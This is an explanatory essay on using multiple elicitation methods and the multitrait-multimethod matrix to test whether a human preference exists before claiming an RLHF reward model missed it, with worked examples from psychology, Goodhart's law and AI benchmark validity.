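# Testing whether a preference exists by comparing elicitation methods, and what this means for claims that a reward model missed it

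## Why a proxy can miss only a preference that exists

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, as a test score stands in for what a student has learned. Developers of AI systems use a proxy called a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score outputs. They then use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. When researchers report that a reward model got something wrong, they usually mean that it gave a high score to an output people did not want. The claim that people did not want the output is harder to support than it looks, because people often form an answer while being asked for it, and a different way of asking can produce a different answer. One response, which draws on psychology and economics, is to ask about the same preference in several ways and treat agreement among the answers as evidence that the preference exists.

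### Goodhart's law and the goal it presupposes

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more precisely, as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They write G(s) for the true goal, which assigns a number to each state s of the world, and M(s) for the proxy. Whoever is in charge knows too little to act on G, and so allows only states in which M(s) reaches some threshold.

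In the simplest case, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise. Selecting states where M is above a high threshold then picks out states where G is high, but also states where the noise was large, so G in the selected states is predictably lower than M. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional effect and argue that it affects every inexact measure. They also describe extremal effects, where selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds; causal effects, where the regulator's own intervention breaks the link; and adversarial effects, where another agent with different goals breaks it.

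The damage depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ greatly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a formal result. As very large discrepancies become more common relative to the spread of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring states falls toward zero, and further selection achieves nothing. If such discrepancies become more common still, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm.

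Each of these statements contains G, the goal. If G does not exist, M = G + noise reduces to noise, and the proxy M has no goal to diverge from.

### The reward model as a proxy for preference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and reports which response is better. A reward model learns scores that predict these reports, and the developer trains a language model to produce responses that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a reward model "is only a proxy for human preference" and that a language model may produce outputs that score highly but that people do not prefer.

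Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, set out the usual mathematics. Human preference takes the form of a "gold" reward, a number for each pair of prompt and response, which nobody observes. The developer has only a proxy reward, fitted to M pairwise comparisons (M is now a count and no longer the proxy). A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the gold reward to what annotators report:

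P(annotator prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β))

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the gold rewards of the two responses, and β sets how noisy the annotator is. The developer then maximizes the proxy reward, subject to a limit K on how far the language model's distribution of responses may move from the starting model's. As K grows, gold reward at first rises roughly with the square root of K. Past some point it stops rising and can fall while the proxy reward still rises, which researchers call overoptimization.

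Nobody observes a human being's gold reward, so experiments that measure a fall in gold reward substitute a program for the human. Aouad and colleagues use a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, have it label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. In the noiseless version, whichever response the large model scores higher counts as preferred, so every comparison except an exact tie has a right answer. This is a sound way to study optimization, and they find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. A developer can use this law to estimate how much additional comparisons would help, assuming each one carries some information about a gold reward. But the law doesn't show whether a human annotator, shown the same pair, would have had a preference at all.

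The Bradley–Terry formula cannot distinguish having no preference from being indifferent or choosing noisily. If Rᵢ equals Rⱼ, it gives a probability of one half, which describes an indifferent person. If β is very large, it gives nearly one half, which can describe a person who has a preference but chooses inconsistently. Someone who has no view and picks at random also produces one half, so the fitted model will represent that person as indifferent or noisy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model also assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. Statisticians have worked on relaxing that assumption by fitting separate preferences to separate people or groups, but this still assumes that each of them has a preference.

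### A small example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model can give three outputs to a prompt. Each output has a true acceptability and a spurious score for a feature that should not count. The faulty reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

| Output | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
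|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At first the reward seems adequate, because it correctly ranks the first output above the second and the model rarely produces the third. Training the model to maximize reward shifts it to the third output, which raises average reward from about 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers average acceptability from about 0.74 to 0.40.

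The verdict that the reward is wrong depends entirely on the column of true acceptability, which the example stipulates. Suppose instead that the column came from a person who rated the three outputs, and that the same person, when asked the most they would pay for each, names the highest sum for the third output, a lower one for the first and the lowest for the second. That is the order of the rewards. The same reward model has then made a bad mistake about the third output if it is measured against the ratings, and no mistake if it is measured against the prices.

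A proxy misses a preference when the preference exists and the proxy ranks the two options the other way. If a person has no preference between two outputs, a reward model may rank them arbitrarily, or may do damage for some other reason, but it has not missed a preference.

### When two ways of asking give two orders

An elicitation method is a way of asking for a preference, and four matter here. In choice, a person picks one of two options. In rating, the person scores each option on a scale. In ranking, the person orders a set of options from best to worst. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up, usually money, to get an option.

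The conflict between ratings and prices in the example above is invented, but such conflicts are common. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews experiments on them going back to 1968. In one, 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Such answers violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. Slovic compares this to weighing objects. To learn which of two objects is heavier, one can compare them on a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale. Both methods give the same order, and if they didn't, one would suspect the instruments. Choosing is like using the pan balance, and rating or pricing is like using the sliding scale, but with preferences the two methods often disagree.

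Slovic's explanation is that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people form their preferences on the spot instead of reporting ones they already hold. They start from a salient number and adjust it, rely on the attribute that seems most important, or ignore differences that look minor, and the form of the question affects which of these they do. A constructed preference is one that someone forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient.

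If a person chooses the air but prices the computer higher, it is unclear which answer a proxy should have matched. Psychologists sometimes say that such a person "overprices" the computer. Slovic warns that this term describes only the direction of the discrepancy, and does not mean that the choice is the true preference and the price a mistake.

Reward models mostly learn from choices, so scoring them against choices is a reasonable way to check their predictions. If a reward model predicts that an annotator will pick A and the annotator picks B, the prediction was wrong, whatever the annotator would have paid for either option. But that error only concerns answers to one kind of question, while the claim that a reward model failed to capture what people want is supposed to hold however they are asked.

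An answer may also reflect no preference at all. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance. The pattern over three interviews was stronger evidence. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers in the second interview should have predicted their answers in the third better than those in the first did, but they predicted them no better.

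Converse concluded that the only plausible model of this pattern divides the public into a core whose opinions never change and a remainder who answer as if by tossing a coin. If six people in twenty hold a firm view and the other fourteen answer at random, about seven of the fourteen will give the same answer again by chance, so about thirteen of the twenty will answer consistently. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electrical power. It fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

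An answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter is now usually called a non-attitude. Converse reported that respondents whose other remarks showed a real concern with an issue gave much steadier answers about it. This was his reply to the objection that his questions were bad and would have produced unstable answers from anybody. However, a steady answer does not prove that a respondent has such a concern, because someone tossing a coin between two sides will give the same answer three times running in one case out of four.

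Researchers have recently raised these worries about AI. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether the annotations behind reward models are preferences at all. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators who have just given a preference fail to notice when experimenters swap it.

### Reliability, validity and the two-step proposal

Repeating a question will expose much random answering, but it may not expose a constructed preference, because the same form of question can lead a person to construct the same answer each time. Someone might always choose cleaner air over a computer, yet always put a higher price on the computer, and each method would look reliable on its own.

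Psychologists have long had terms for this difference. Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that is not random error, and researchers commonly estimate it by repeating the measurement. Validity is whether the measure captures what it is supposed to. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe both as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. They treat the two as regions on a continuum, since methods can be more or less independent of each other. Their matrix is a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

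*Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers not to trust a high reward score and to test the final system against, among other things, human judgments held out from training. If those judgments come from the same comparison task as the training data, they lie toward the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. Testing against them can reveal that a reward model fits its data badly, but it cannot show that annotators would order the outputs the same way if asked differently.

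Under this proposal, researchers first ask a person about the same two options by choice, rating, ranking and willingness to pay. They treat agreement among the methods, beyond what chance would produce, as evidence that the person has a preference. They then claim that a reward model missed the preference only if the methods agree and the model ranks the options the other way.

The reasoning behind comparing methods was published long ago, but Campbell and Fiske developed it for traits such as intelligence and honesty. Using it to test whether a preference exists extends their work. The restriction on claims about reward models is an inference from that extension, and no publication appears to connect the test to such claims. When the methods disagree about two outputs, there is no support for claiming either that the reward model missed a preference or that it judged the outputs correctly.

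### Three readings of disagreement

When two elicitation methods get conflicting answers from the same person, that single pair of answers fits at least three accounts of that person.

The person may have no preference. Slovic's article opens with a passage by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of balls and strikes that "they ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler think the evidence fits this umpire's view best. If they are right, the person forms both the choice and the price when asked, and had no earlier preference for a proxy to miss. Converse's coin-tossers are the extreme case, because they don't form a firm preference even when asked.

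The person may instead have a preference that the methods measure badly. The first of the three umpires, who calls them as he sees them, thinks values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* (1995) defends a view of this kind. The underlying values can stay constant while the responses differ, given the right model of how each task turns values into responses. If so, the reward model may well have missed the preference, but nobody can tell until someone corrects the measurements.

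The preference may also be real but vague. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people have many goals they cannot reduce to one scale, so they can only partially order their options. For example, an annotator may value both brevity and thoroughness. Response A is brief, response B is thorough, and response C is neither. The annotator prefers both A and B to C but has no settled order between A and B. Required to choose between A and B, the annotator will pick one, but when asked to price them, may put a higher price on the other. A reward model that ranks C above A has missed a preference, but ranking A and B in either order contradicts none of the annotator's preferences.

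## Setting up the multitrait-multimethod test for preferences

When a person chooses one output over another and also puts a higher price on it, the agreement may come from a preference, luck, or something that influences both answers, such as a habit of favoring longer outputs. Campbell and Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix to separate such explanations. The test for preferences uses the same matrix structure and the same criteria for interpreting it.

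### The four kinds of correlation

A questionnaire about honesty picks up differences in honesty but also in how people answer questionnaires, since some people agree with almost any statement. Campbell and Fiske therefore treat every measure as a combination of a trait and a method. To find out how much each contributes, researchers measure at least two traits, each by the same two or more methods, in the same people. The matrix of correlations between these measures contains four kinds of correlation.

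| Trait | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Honesty by questionnaire, asked twice (this is the reliability) |
| Same | Different | Honesty by questionnaire and honesty as friends rate it |
| Different | Same | Honesty and courtesy, both as friends rate them |
| Different | Different | Honesty by questionnaire and courtesy as friends rate it |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the matrix:

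1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of these correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use. If honesty goes with courtesy more than with poise in the questionnaire, it should do so in the friends' ratings.

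The first criterion concerns convergence and the rest concern discrimination. Campbell and Fiske said the second seems too obvious to state, yet they found that published tests often failed it. They thought failing the third was probably typical of research on individual differences. The best data they could find were ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits, made by the trainees themselves, their teammates and the assessment staff. Even there, only 13 traits had correlations between methods that were clearly higher than the comparison correlations between different traits for every pair of methods. The data did better on the fourth criterion. Across the 231 pairs of traits, the correlations in the teammates' ratings closely resembled those in the self-ratings (r = .84).

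### Why convergence proves little without discrimination

One of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske reprint compares ratings by peers with objective measures in 166 people. Rated intelligence correlated .46 with measured intelligence, but it also correlated .46 with measured effort, even though the two objective measures correlated only .10 with each other. The peers were apparently reporting a general good impression. Someone who saw only the first correlation would have taken it as evidence of convergence and concluded that peers could judge intelligence.

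The same could happen with preferences. Suppose that people who rate accuracy as important in a chatbot's answers also offer more money for accuracy than other people do. If their offers for warmth are higher by the same amount, the researcher may only have found people who are enthusiastic about chatbots.

Low correlations between different traits are no use on their own either. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automatic methods for extracting psychological profiles from text. Scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average between the two methods, and scores for different traits correlated about as weakly. The paper takes the weak correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method confuses distinct traits, but random scores would also correlate weakly.

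Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar requirement in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a paper on AI judges, which are language models that score other models' outputs. They argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change it when a small edit alters that quality. They also show that predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in one of them. An annotator who went by length alone could choose the longer answer, rate it higher and price it higher every time, and the methods would converge perfectly. To find out whether the annotator values thoroughness or just responds to length, researchers have to measure the two separately or vary one while holding the other fixed.

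### What can serve as a trait and as a method

For preferences, the methods are choice, rating, ranking and willingness to pay (WTP). The trait can be the value a person puts on a particular option, such as one answer to one prompt, or the weight they put on an attribute, meaning how much a given improvement in accuracy or brevity adds to the value of an answer. Values of options are closer to what a reward model scores, while weights can be used to predict preferences about answers people haven't been asked about.

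Decision analysts have long used several methods to measure how much weight people give to each attribute of an option. John and Edwards (1978) distinguish direct methods, which ask people how important an attribute is, from indirect ones, which infer the weights from judgments of whole options. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods, one of which put a price on each attribute. Agreement among the weights served as a measure of convergent validity. Results of such comparisons are mixed at best. Jaccard, Brinberg and Ackerman (1986) compared six methods in *Assessing Attribute Importance* and found rather low convergence for both cars and contraceptives.

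Low convergence may mean that the researchers measured more than one thing. *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement* (Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues) reviews the ten most common methods and argues that "importance" has several dimensions, which different methods capture. It found convergence among methods that should capture the same dimension. A researcher should therefore specify the trait before comparing methods. "How important is accuracy?" is too vague, because one person may be thinking of a wrong date and another of a wrong dose of medicine. A more specific question, such as "How much better is an answer with no factual errors than the same answer with one?", can be put as a choice, a rating or a price.

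A similar problem arises when annotators apply different criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference. Measuring informativeness and supportiveness as separate traits could reveal it, because the first annotator's helpfulness judgments would correlate more with informativeness and the second's more with supportiveness.

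Each method also raises or lowers all of a person's answers together in its own way. Wealthier people can offer to pay more for every attribute, and some people use only the top of a rating scale. Choices let us estimate only the ratio of a difference in reward to β, the noise term in the Bradley–Terry formula, so someone who chooses very consistently will seem to put a larger weight on everything. These effects are method variance, and they increase the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.

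Rescaling each person's weights to add up to one removes these differences in level, but it also means that if one weight rises, the others must fall. Three weights that vary equally and are equally related to each other will then correlate −.5, whatever people prefer. Less drastic adjustments also change the matrix a good deal. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, treats nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. Subtracting each participant's own average lowered the mean correlation for the same trait across methods from .74 to .62, and the mean correlation between different traits within a method from .31 to −.07. Researchers should decide on any such adjustment before they look at the matrix, and also report the unadjusted matrix.

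### Correlation across people and agreement within a person

Campbell and Fiske's correlations are calculated across people. For one option, such as answer A, they measure whether the people who value it more by one method also value it more by another. A claim that a reward model missed somebody's preference is instead about whether that person puts A above B. Two methods can agree completely on one of these questions and disagree completely on the other, as these invented numbers show.

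| Person | Rating of A | Rating of B | WTP for A | WTP for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | $1 | $2 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | $2 | $3 |
| Chloe | 8 | 7 | $3 | $4 |

Across the three people, ratings and prices correlate perfectly for A and for B separately. Yet all three rate A higher than B but price B higher than A. Adding the same amount to everyone's price for B doesn't change the correlation, so a correlation can fail to detect the kind of reversal that Slovic reviewed.

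Conversely, the correlations across people can be close to zero even when everyone has a clear preference. If everyone prefers A to B by about the same margin under every method, the small differences between people are mostly error. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations are lower in a sample where people differ little on the trait.

To test one person's preference, researchers need to compare methods within that person, across options. The person chooses among, rates, ranks and prices the same set of answers, and the researchers check how often two methods put a pair of answers in the same order. A common summary is Kendall's tau:

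τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

With five answers there are ten pairs. If ratings and prices agree on eight of them and disagree on two, τ is 0.6. Agreement on a single pair is weak evidence, because four methods that each picked an answer by coin toss would all favor the same one an eighth of the time. The answers must also be hard enough to rank, since any method will favor an answer that is better in every respect. Krabbe and colleagues raised this problem about comparisons of methods for valuing health states.

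The researchers can also test discrimination within one person by having that person judge the same answers on another trait, such as how long each answer seems or how popular it would be with other people. They can then build an MTMM matrix for that person, correlating across answers instead of across people, and apply the same four criteria. If the person's prices correlate more strongly with their popularity estimates than with their choices, the prices are poor evidence of what that person wants.

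A claim such as "this annotator prefers A to B" therefore rests on agreement within a person across options. Correlation across people supports the claim that members of a group differ in how much they value A, or in how much weight they put on accuracy, and that these differences do not depend on how researchers ask. A developer who wants to fit separate reward models to different kinds of annotator needs this second kind of evidence. "Most annotators prefer A to B" is a count of individual preferences, so it needs the comparison within each person even though it describes a group.

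Correlations for a mixed group can also differ from those in every subgroup. The averages of .74 and .31 in *EviDial* combine data from two languages. They were .84 and .51 in the Chinese data and .55 and .05 in the English data, so different traits were much harder to tell apart in Chinese.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 300 people choose between chatbot answers, rate them, and say how much they would pay for them. The answers vary in accuracy, brevity and warmth, and researchers use each method to estimate how much weight each person puts on each attribute. In the matrix below, A, B and W stand for accuracy, brevity and warmth, and 1, 2 and 3 stand for choice, rating and willingness to pay (WTP). Adding ranking as a fourth method would add three rows and three columns. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different methods for the same attribute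 are in bold. All the numbers are invented.

| | A1 | B1 | W1 | A2 | B2 | W2 | A3 | B3 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (.74) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | .36 | (.74) | | | | | | | |
| W1 | .23 | .16 | (.74) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **.64** | .26 | .13 | (.80) | | | | | |
| B2 | .26 | **.64** | .06 | .42 | (.80) | | | | |
| W2 | .13 | .06 | **.64** | .29 | .22 | (.80) | | | |
| A3 | **.56** | .22 | .11 | **.56** | .22 | .11 | (.74) | | |
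| B3 | .22 | **.56** | .06 | .22 | **.56** | .06 | .45 | (.74) | |
| W3 | .11 | .06 | **.56** | .11 | .06 | **.56** | .35 | .30 | (.74) |

The matrix meets all four criteria. The bold correlations are all at least .56, so the methods converge. They exceed the highest correlation between measures that share neither attribute nor method, which is .26. They also exceed the highest correlation between different attributes measured by the same method, which is .45, for accuracy and brevity by WTP. The pattern is stable across methods, with accuracy and brevity always the most closely related attributes and brevity and warmth the least.

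Willingness to pay (WTP) has the most method variance. Brevity and warmth correlate .30 when both are measured by WTP, but only .06 when one is measured by WTP and the other by choice or rating. Wealth could produce this gap, because richer people would pay more for both.

The numbers can be changed so that the test fails in two different ways.

| Kind of correlation | First matrix | Separate biases | Shared bias |
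|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, same method | .74 to .80 | .75 | .75 |
| Same attribute, different methods | .56 to .64 | .20 | .65 |
| Different attributes, same method | .16 to .45 | .57 to .63 | .66 to .69 |
| Different attributes, different methods | .06 to .26 | .02 to .08 | .56 to .59 |

In the column of separate biases, each method mostly measures its own response habit. The answers are as reliable as before, and with 300 people a correlation of .20 is clearly above zero. But a person's price for accuracy now predicts their price for warmth far better than it predicts their choices on accuracy. When methods fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether neither method measures the trait well, one of them measures something else, or the trait "is not a functional unity" and the responses are specific to each test. For preferences, the third explanation would mean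 that people have one way of choosing and another way of pricing, with no general weight on accuracy behind both.

The shared bias is more dangerous because convergence stays high. A researcher who measured only one attribute, accuracy, would find a correlation of .65 between methods and report a success. The failure shows up only when the other attributes are measured too, because different attributes correlate at .66 to .69 within a method and almost as highly between methods. This could happen if some respondents took the task more seriously than others, and so chose more consistently, gave higher ratings and offered more money for every attribute.

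### Splitting an answer into trait, method and error

The three sets of numbers come from one simple model. Each measure is a sum:

answer = t × trait + m × method + error

Trait and method are scores that differ from person to person, scaled to have a variance of 1, and t and m are how strongly the answer depends on them. The answer also has a variance of 1. Trait scores are unrelated to method scores, and error is unrelated to everything. Let φ be the correlation between two traits and ψ the correlation between two methods, where a positive ψ means that people whose ratings run high across the board also tend to offer high prices across the board. The four kinds of correlation are then:

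- same trait, same method: t² + m²
- same trait, different methods: t₁t₂ + m₁m₂ψ
- different traits, same method: t²φ + m²
- different traits, different methods: t₁t₂φ + m₁m₂ψ

In the first matrix, t is .8 for choice and rating and .7 for WTP, and the method share m² is .10 for choice, .16 for rating and .25 for WTP. The methods are unrelated (ψ = 0), and φ is .4 for accuracy and brevity, .2 for accuracy and warmth, and .1 for brevity and warmth. The correlation between accuracy and brevity, both measured by rating, is therefore .64 × .4 + .16 = .42, as in the matrix. For the shared bias, the φ values are the same, but the trait share t² is only .10, the method share is .65 and ψ is .85.

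Researchers have to infer the shares from the correlations, but different shares can produce the same correlations. A trait share of .60, a method share of .15, trait correlations of .90, .87 and .85, and a ψ of .35 would produce exactly the same correlations as the case of shared bias. In the shared-bias account, people hardly differ in their weights on particular attributes, and a common response style produces most of the agreement. In the alternative account, people differ a lot in how much they care about good answers, but those who care about one attribute care about all of them. Researchers cannot distinguish the two accounts by collecting more data of this kind.

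The gap between the correlation for the same trait across methods and the correlation for different traits across methods stays fixed. It is only .06 to .09 in the case of shared bias, on both accounts, and at least .34 in the first matrix. Campbell and Fiske made much the same point without the algebra when they wrote that in practice researchers can perhaps only hope for "relative validity," meaning common variance specific to a trait, over and above what the methods share. They illustrated this with tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge in verbal and pictorial form. An earlier analysis had attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, and they argued that interpreting this factor would require more distinct methods and more independent traits.

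Confirmatory factor models estimate the shares by fitting equations like these to the data. They differ mainly in what they assume about the methods, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. The correlated-trait–correlated-method model comes closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea. It lets traits correlate with each other and methods correlate with each other. But fitting it often fails, either by not reaching a solution or by returning impossible results such as negative error variances. This can happen even with data simulated to match the model. The example suggests one reason, which is that very different solutions fit almost equally well when the t's and m's are about equal.

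The alternatives avoid some of these failures by assuming more. One sets the correlations between methods to zero. Another drops the method factors and lets errors correlate within a method but not between methods. In the case of shared bias, both would attribute 65% of the variance to the traits, because neither includes another source for variance shared across methods. The only sign of a problem would be the high estimated correlations between the traits, .86 to .91.

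Another model omits the factor for one method, which makes that method the standard for the others. If the standard is choice, everything that people's choices reliably reflect is treated as trait, including any bias specific to choosing. This may suit a developer who only wants to predict choices, but it is a poor test of whether a preference exists because it assumes that choice reveals the true preference. Slovic warned against that assumption.

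Marsh and colleagues report that experts do not agree on which model to use. They propose returning to the four criteria and adding a fifth, which compares the average correlation among traits from one method to the next. They measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, estimate the correlations with measurement error removed, and formally test whether, for example, the average correlation for the same trait exceeds the average for different traits. They demonstrate this on 18,047 students, with school subjects taking the place of methods. For the chatbot example, this would mean using each method to ask about several different improvements in accuracy. The approach handles random error well, but the ambiguity about shared bias would remain even if the measures were perfectly reliable.

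### The same criteria applied to AI benchmarks

In 2026 several groups brought the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix to language model evaluation. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes organizing evaluation as an MTMM matrix whose methods include direct prompting and prompting in other languages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates models' scores on a new personality questionnaire with their scores on an established one. Two questionnaires are fairly similar methods, however. The sample is also small. With only 25 models, a correlation must reach about .40 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

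In the largest application, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, treating concepts as traits and models as people. They excluded eight benchmarks that did not separate the models or gave unreliable rankings, then checked how similarly the remaining 48 ranked the models.

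Safety benchmarks often failed to converge. Correlations between two benchmarks for bias, two for refusal or two for detecting unsafe content were frequently near zero or negative. Capability benchmarks converged, but most did not discriminate between capabilities. A reasoning benchmark typically correlated with a knowledge benchmark about as strongly as with another reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average. Its questions may explain this. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

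Desai and colleagues also looked for method variance. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they compared how much a shared concept and a shared score format, such as multiple choice or free text scored by an AI judge, made two benchmarks more similar. Format had about twice the effect of concept (.275 against .138). When they distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, the effect of format rose to .526 and a shared concept no longer made benchmarks more similar.

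Their benchmarks do not cross every concept with every method, as a full MTMM design would, and they had to assign many of the concepts themselves because the documentation was vague. They therefore treat weak convergence as a reason to look closer and do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make all the capability benchmarks agree. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers fit ordinary factor models to benchmark scores, the dominant factor appears to stand in for model size. Size can be measured separately, and Kearns accounts for it in an alternative model. To do the same with people, researchers would have to measure things like wealth and effort.

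## Choosing the methods and keeping the answers independent

Agreement between two elicitation methods is evidence of a preference only if the methods could easily have disagreed. Almost anyone will give the same answer when a question is slightly reworded. Researchers therefore need methods with different known distortions and a procedure that stops people from copying their answers from one method to the next.

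### What each method yields

Choosing between two chatbot answers ranks them but doesn't measure how far apart they are. People also tend to give the attribute they consider most important more weight when choosing than under other methods, which psychologists call the prominence effect.

Ranking orders every pair in a set at once, but it doesn't show how far apart the options are either. Its particular weakness is that an option's position can depend on what else is in the set. Simonson and Tversky argued that an option is more attractive when it is in the middle of a set than when it is at an extreme. They studied choices from sets, but people who rank a set face the same influence. An answer of medium length might rank higher next to a very short one and a very long one than next to two long ones.

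Rating each option, say from 0 to 10, suggests how far apart the options are as well as how they rank, but a point on the scale has no fixed size. The rating also depends on what the person knows about the range of possible options. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) had students rate a fictional university applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one exam score. Students who knew nothing else about the exam gave an average rating of 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores gave average ratings of 3.0 and 8.3.

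Willingness to pay (WTP) ranks the options and measures the distances between them in a familiar unit. Its characteristic distortion is scale compatibility, where an attribute gets more weight because it is on the same scale as the answer. For example, people answering in dollars give more weight to features stated in dollars.

### How the method changes the weights

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, observed both distortions in one experiment. They gave 200 students 12 pairs of bets. Each pair contained a safe bet, with a high chance of a small prize, and a risky bet, with a lower chance of a larger one. Students chose between the bets and put a price on each. In a matching task, they also filled in a missing probability or payoff to make the two bets equally attractive.

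| Task | Answers favoring the safe bet |
|---|---|
| Choice | 76% |
| Filling in a probability | 73% |
| Filling in a payoff | 47% |
| Pricing | 37% |

Scale compatibility explains the gap between the two matching tasks. People who answer with a probability give more weight to the chance of winning, which favors the safe bet, and people who answer in dollars give more weight to the prize. Choice uses neither scale, so if compatibility were the only influence, the result for choice should fall between 47% and 73%, but it was slightly above 73%.

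Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to prominence. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had shown in 1988 that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. If the chance of winning matters more to people than the size of the prize, prominence will shift their choices toward the safe bet. But Slovic and colleagues adopted this assumption only after seeing the results, so the experiment alone is fairly weak evidence for prominence.

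A study of options without risk gives better support. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) asked people about options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose than when they matched or gave monetary values, and ratings fell in between. This prominence effect was much stronger than scale compatibility for these options.

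Both distortions fit a model called contingent weighting, in which people combine the same attributes under every method but the method changes the weights. For a bet with probability P of winning X dollars, the version for choice and pricing is:

score = log P + w × log X

The weight w measures how much the payoff counts relative to the probability. One pair in the experiment was a 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16. The safe bet scores higher whenever w is below log(35/11) / log(16/4), or about 0.83. Someone with a w of 0.7 when choosing and 1.0 when pricing will choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. For this pair, 80% of answers favored the safe bet in choice, but only 29% did in pricing. Slovic and colleagues also estimated w for each of 179 people from an earlier study, and it was larger in pricing than in choice for 87% of them.

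If compatibility between prices and payoffs causes the disagreement, the disagreement should shrink when the prizes are not money. In another of their experiments, people chose the safe bet but priced the risky bet higher in 41% of answers when the prizes were cash, and in 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and trips. Most chatbot answers have no dollar payoff either, so scale compatibility should distort their prices less. Prominence is the bigger worry. If people care most about accuracy, they may choose a slightly more accurate answer over a much clearer one, yet offer more money for the clearer one.

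Knowing the direction of a distortion helps researchers select pairs. They can include some in which one answer is slightly more accurate and the other is better in every other way. If a person both chooses the less accurate answer and offers more for it, prominence cannot explain the agreement.

### Judging options together or one at a time

Choice and ranking require people to see the options together, while researchers usually collect ratings and prices one option at a time. Seeing the options together rather than separately can change people's order of preference, even when the method stays the same.

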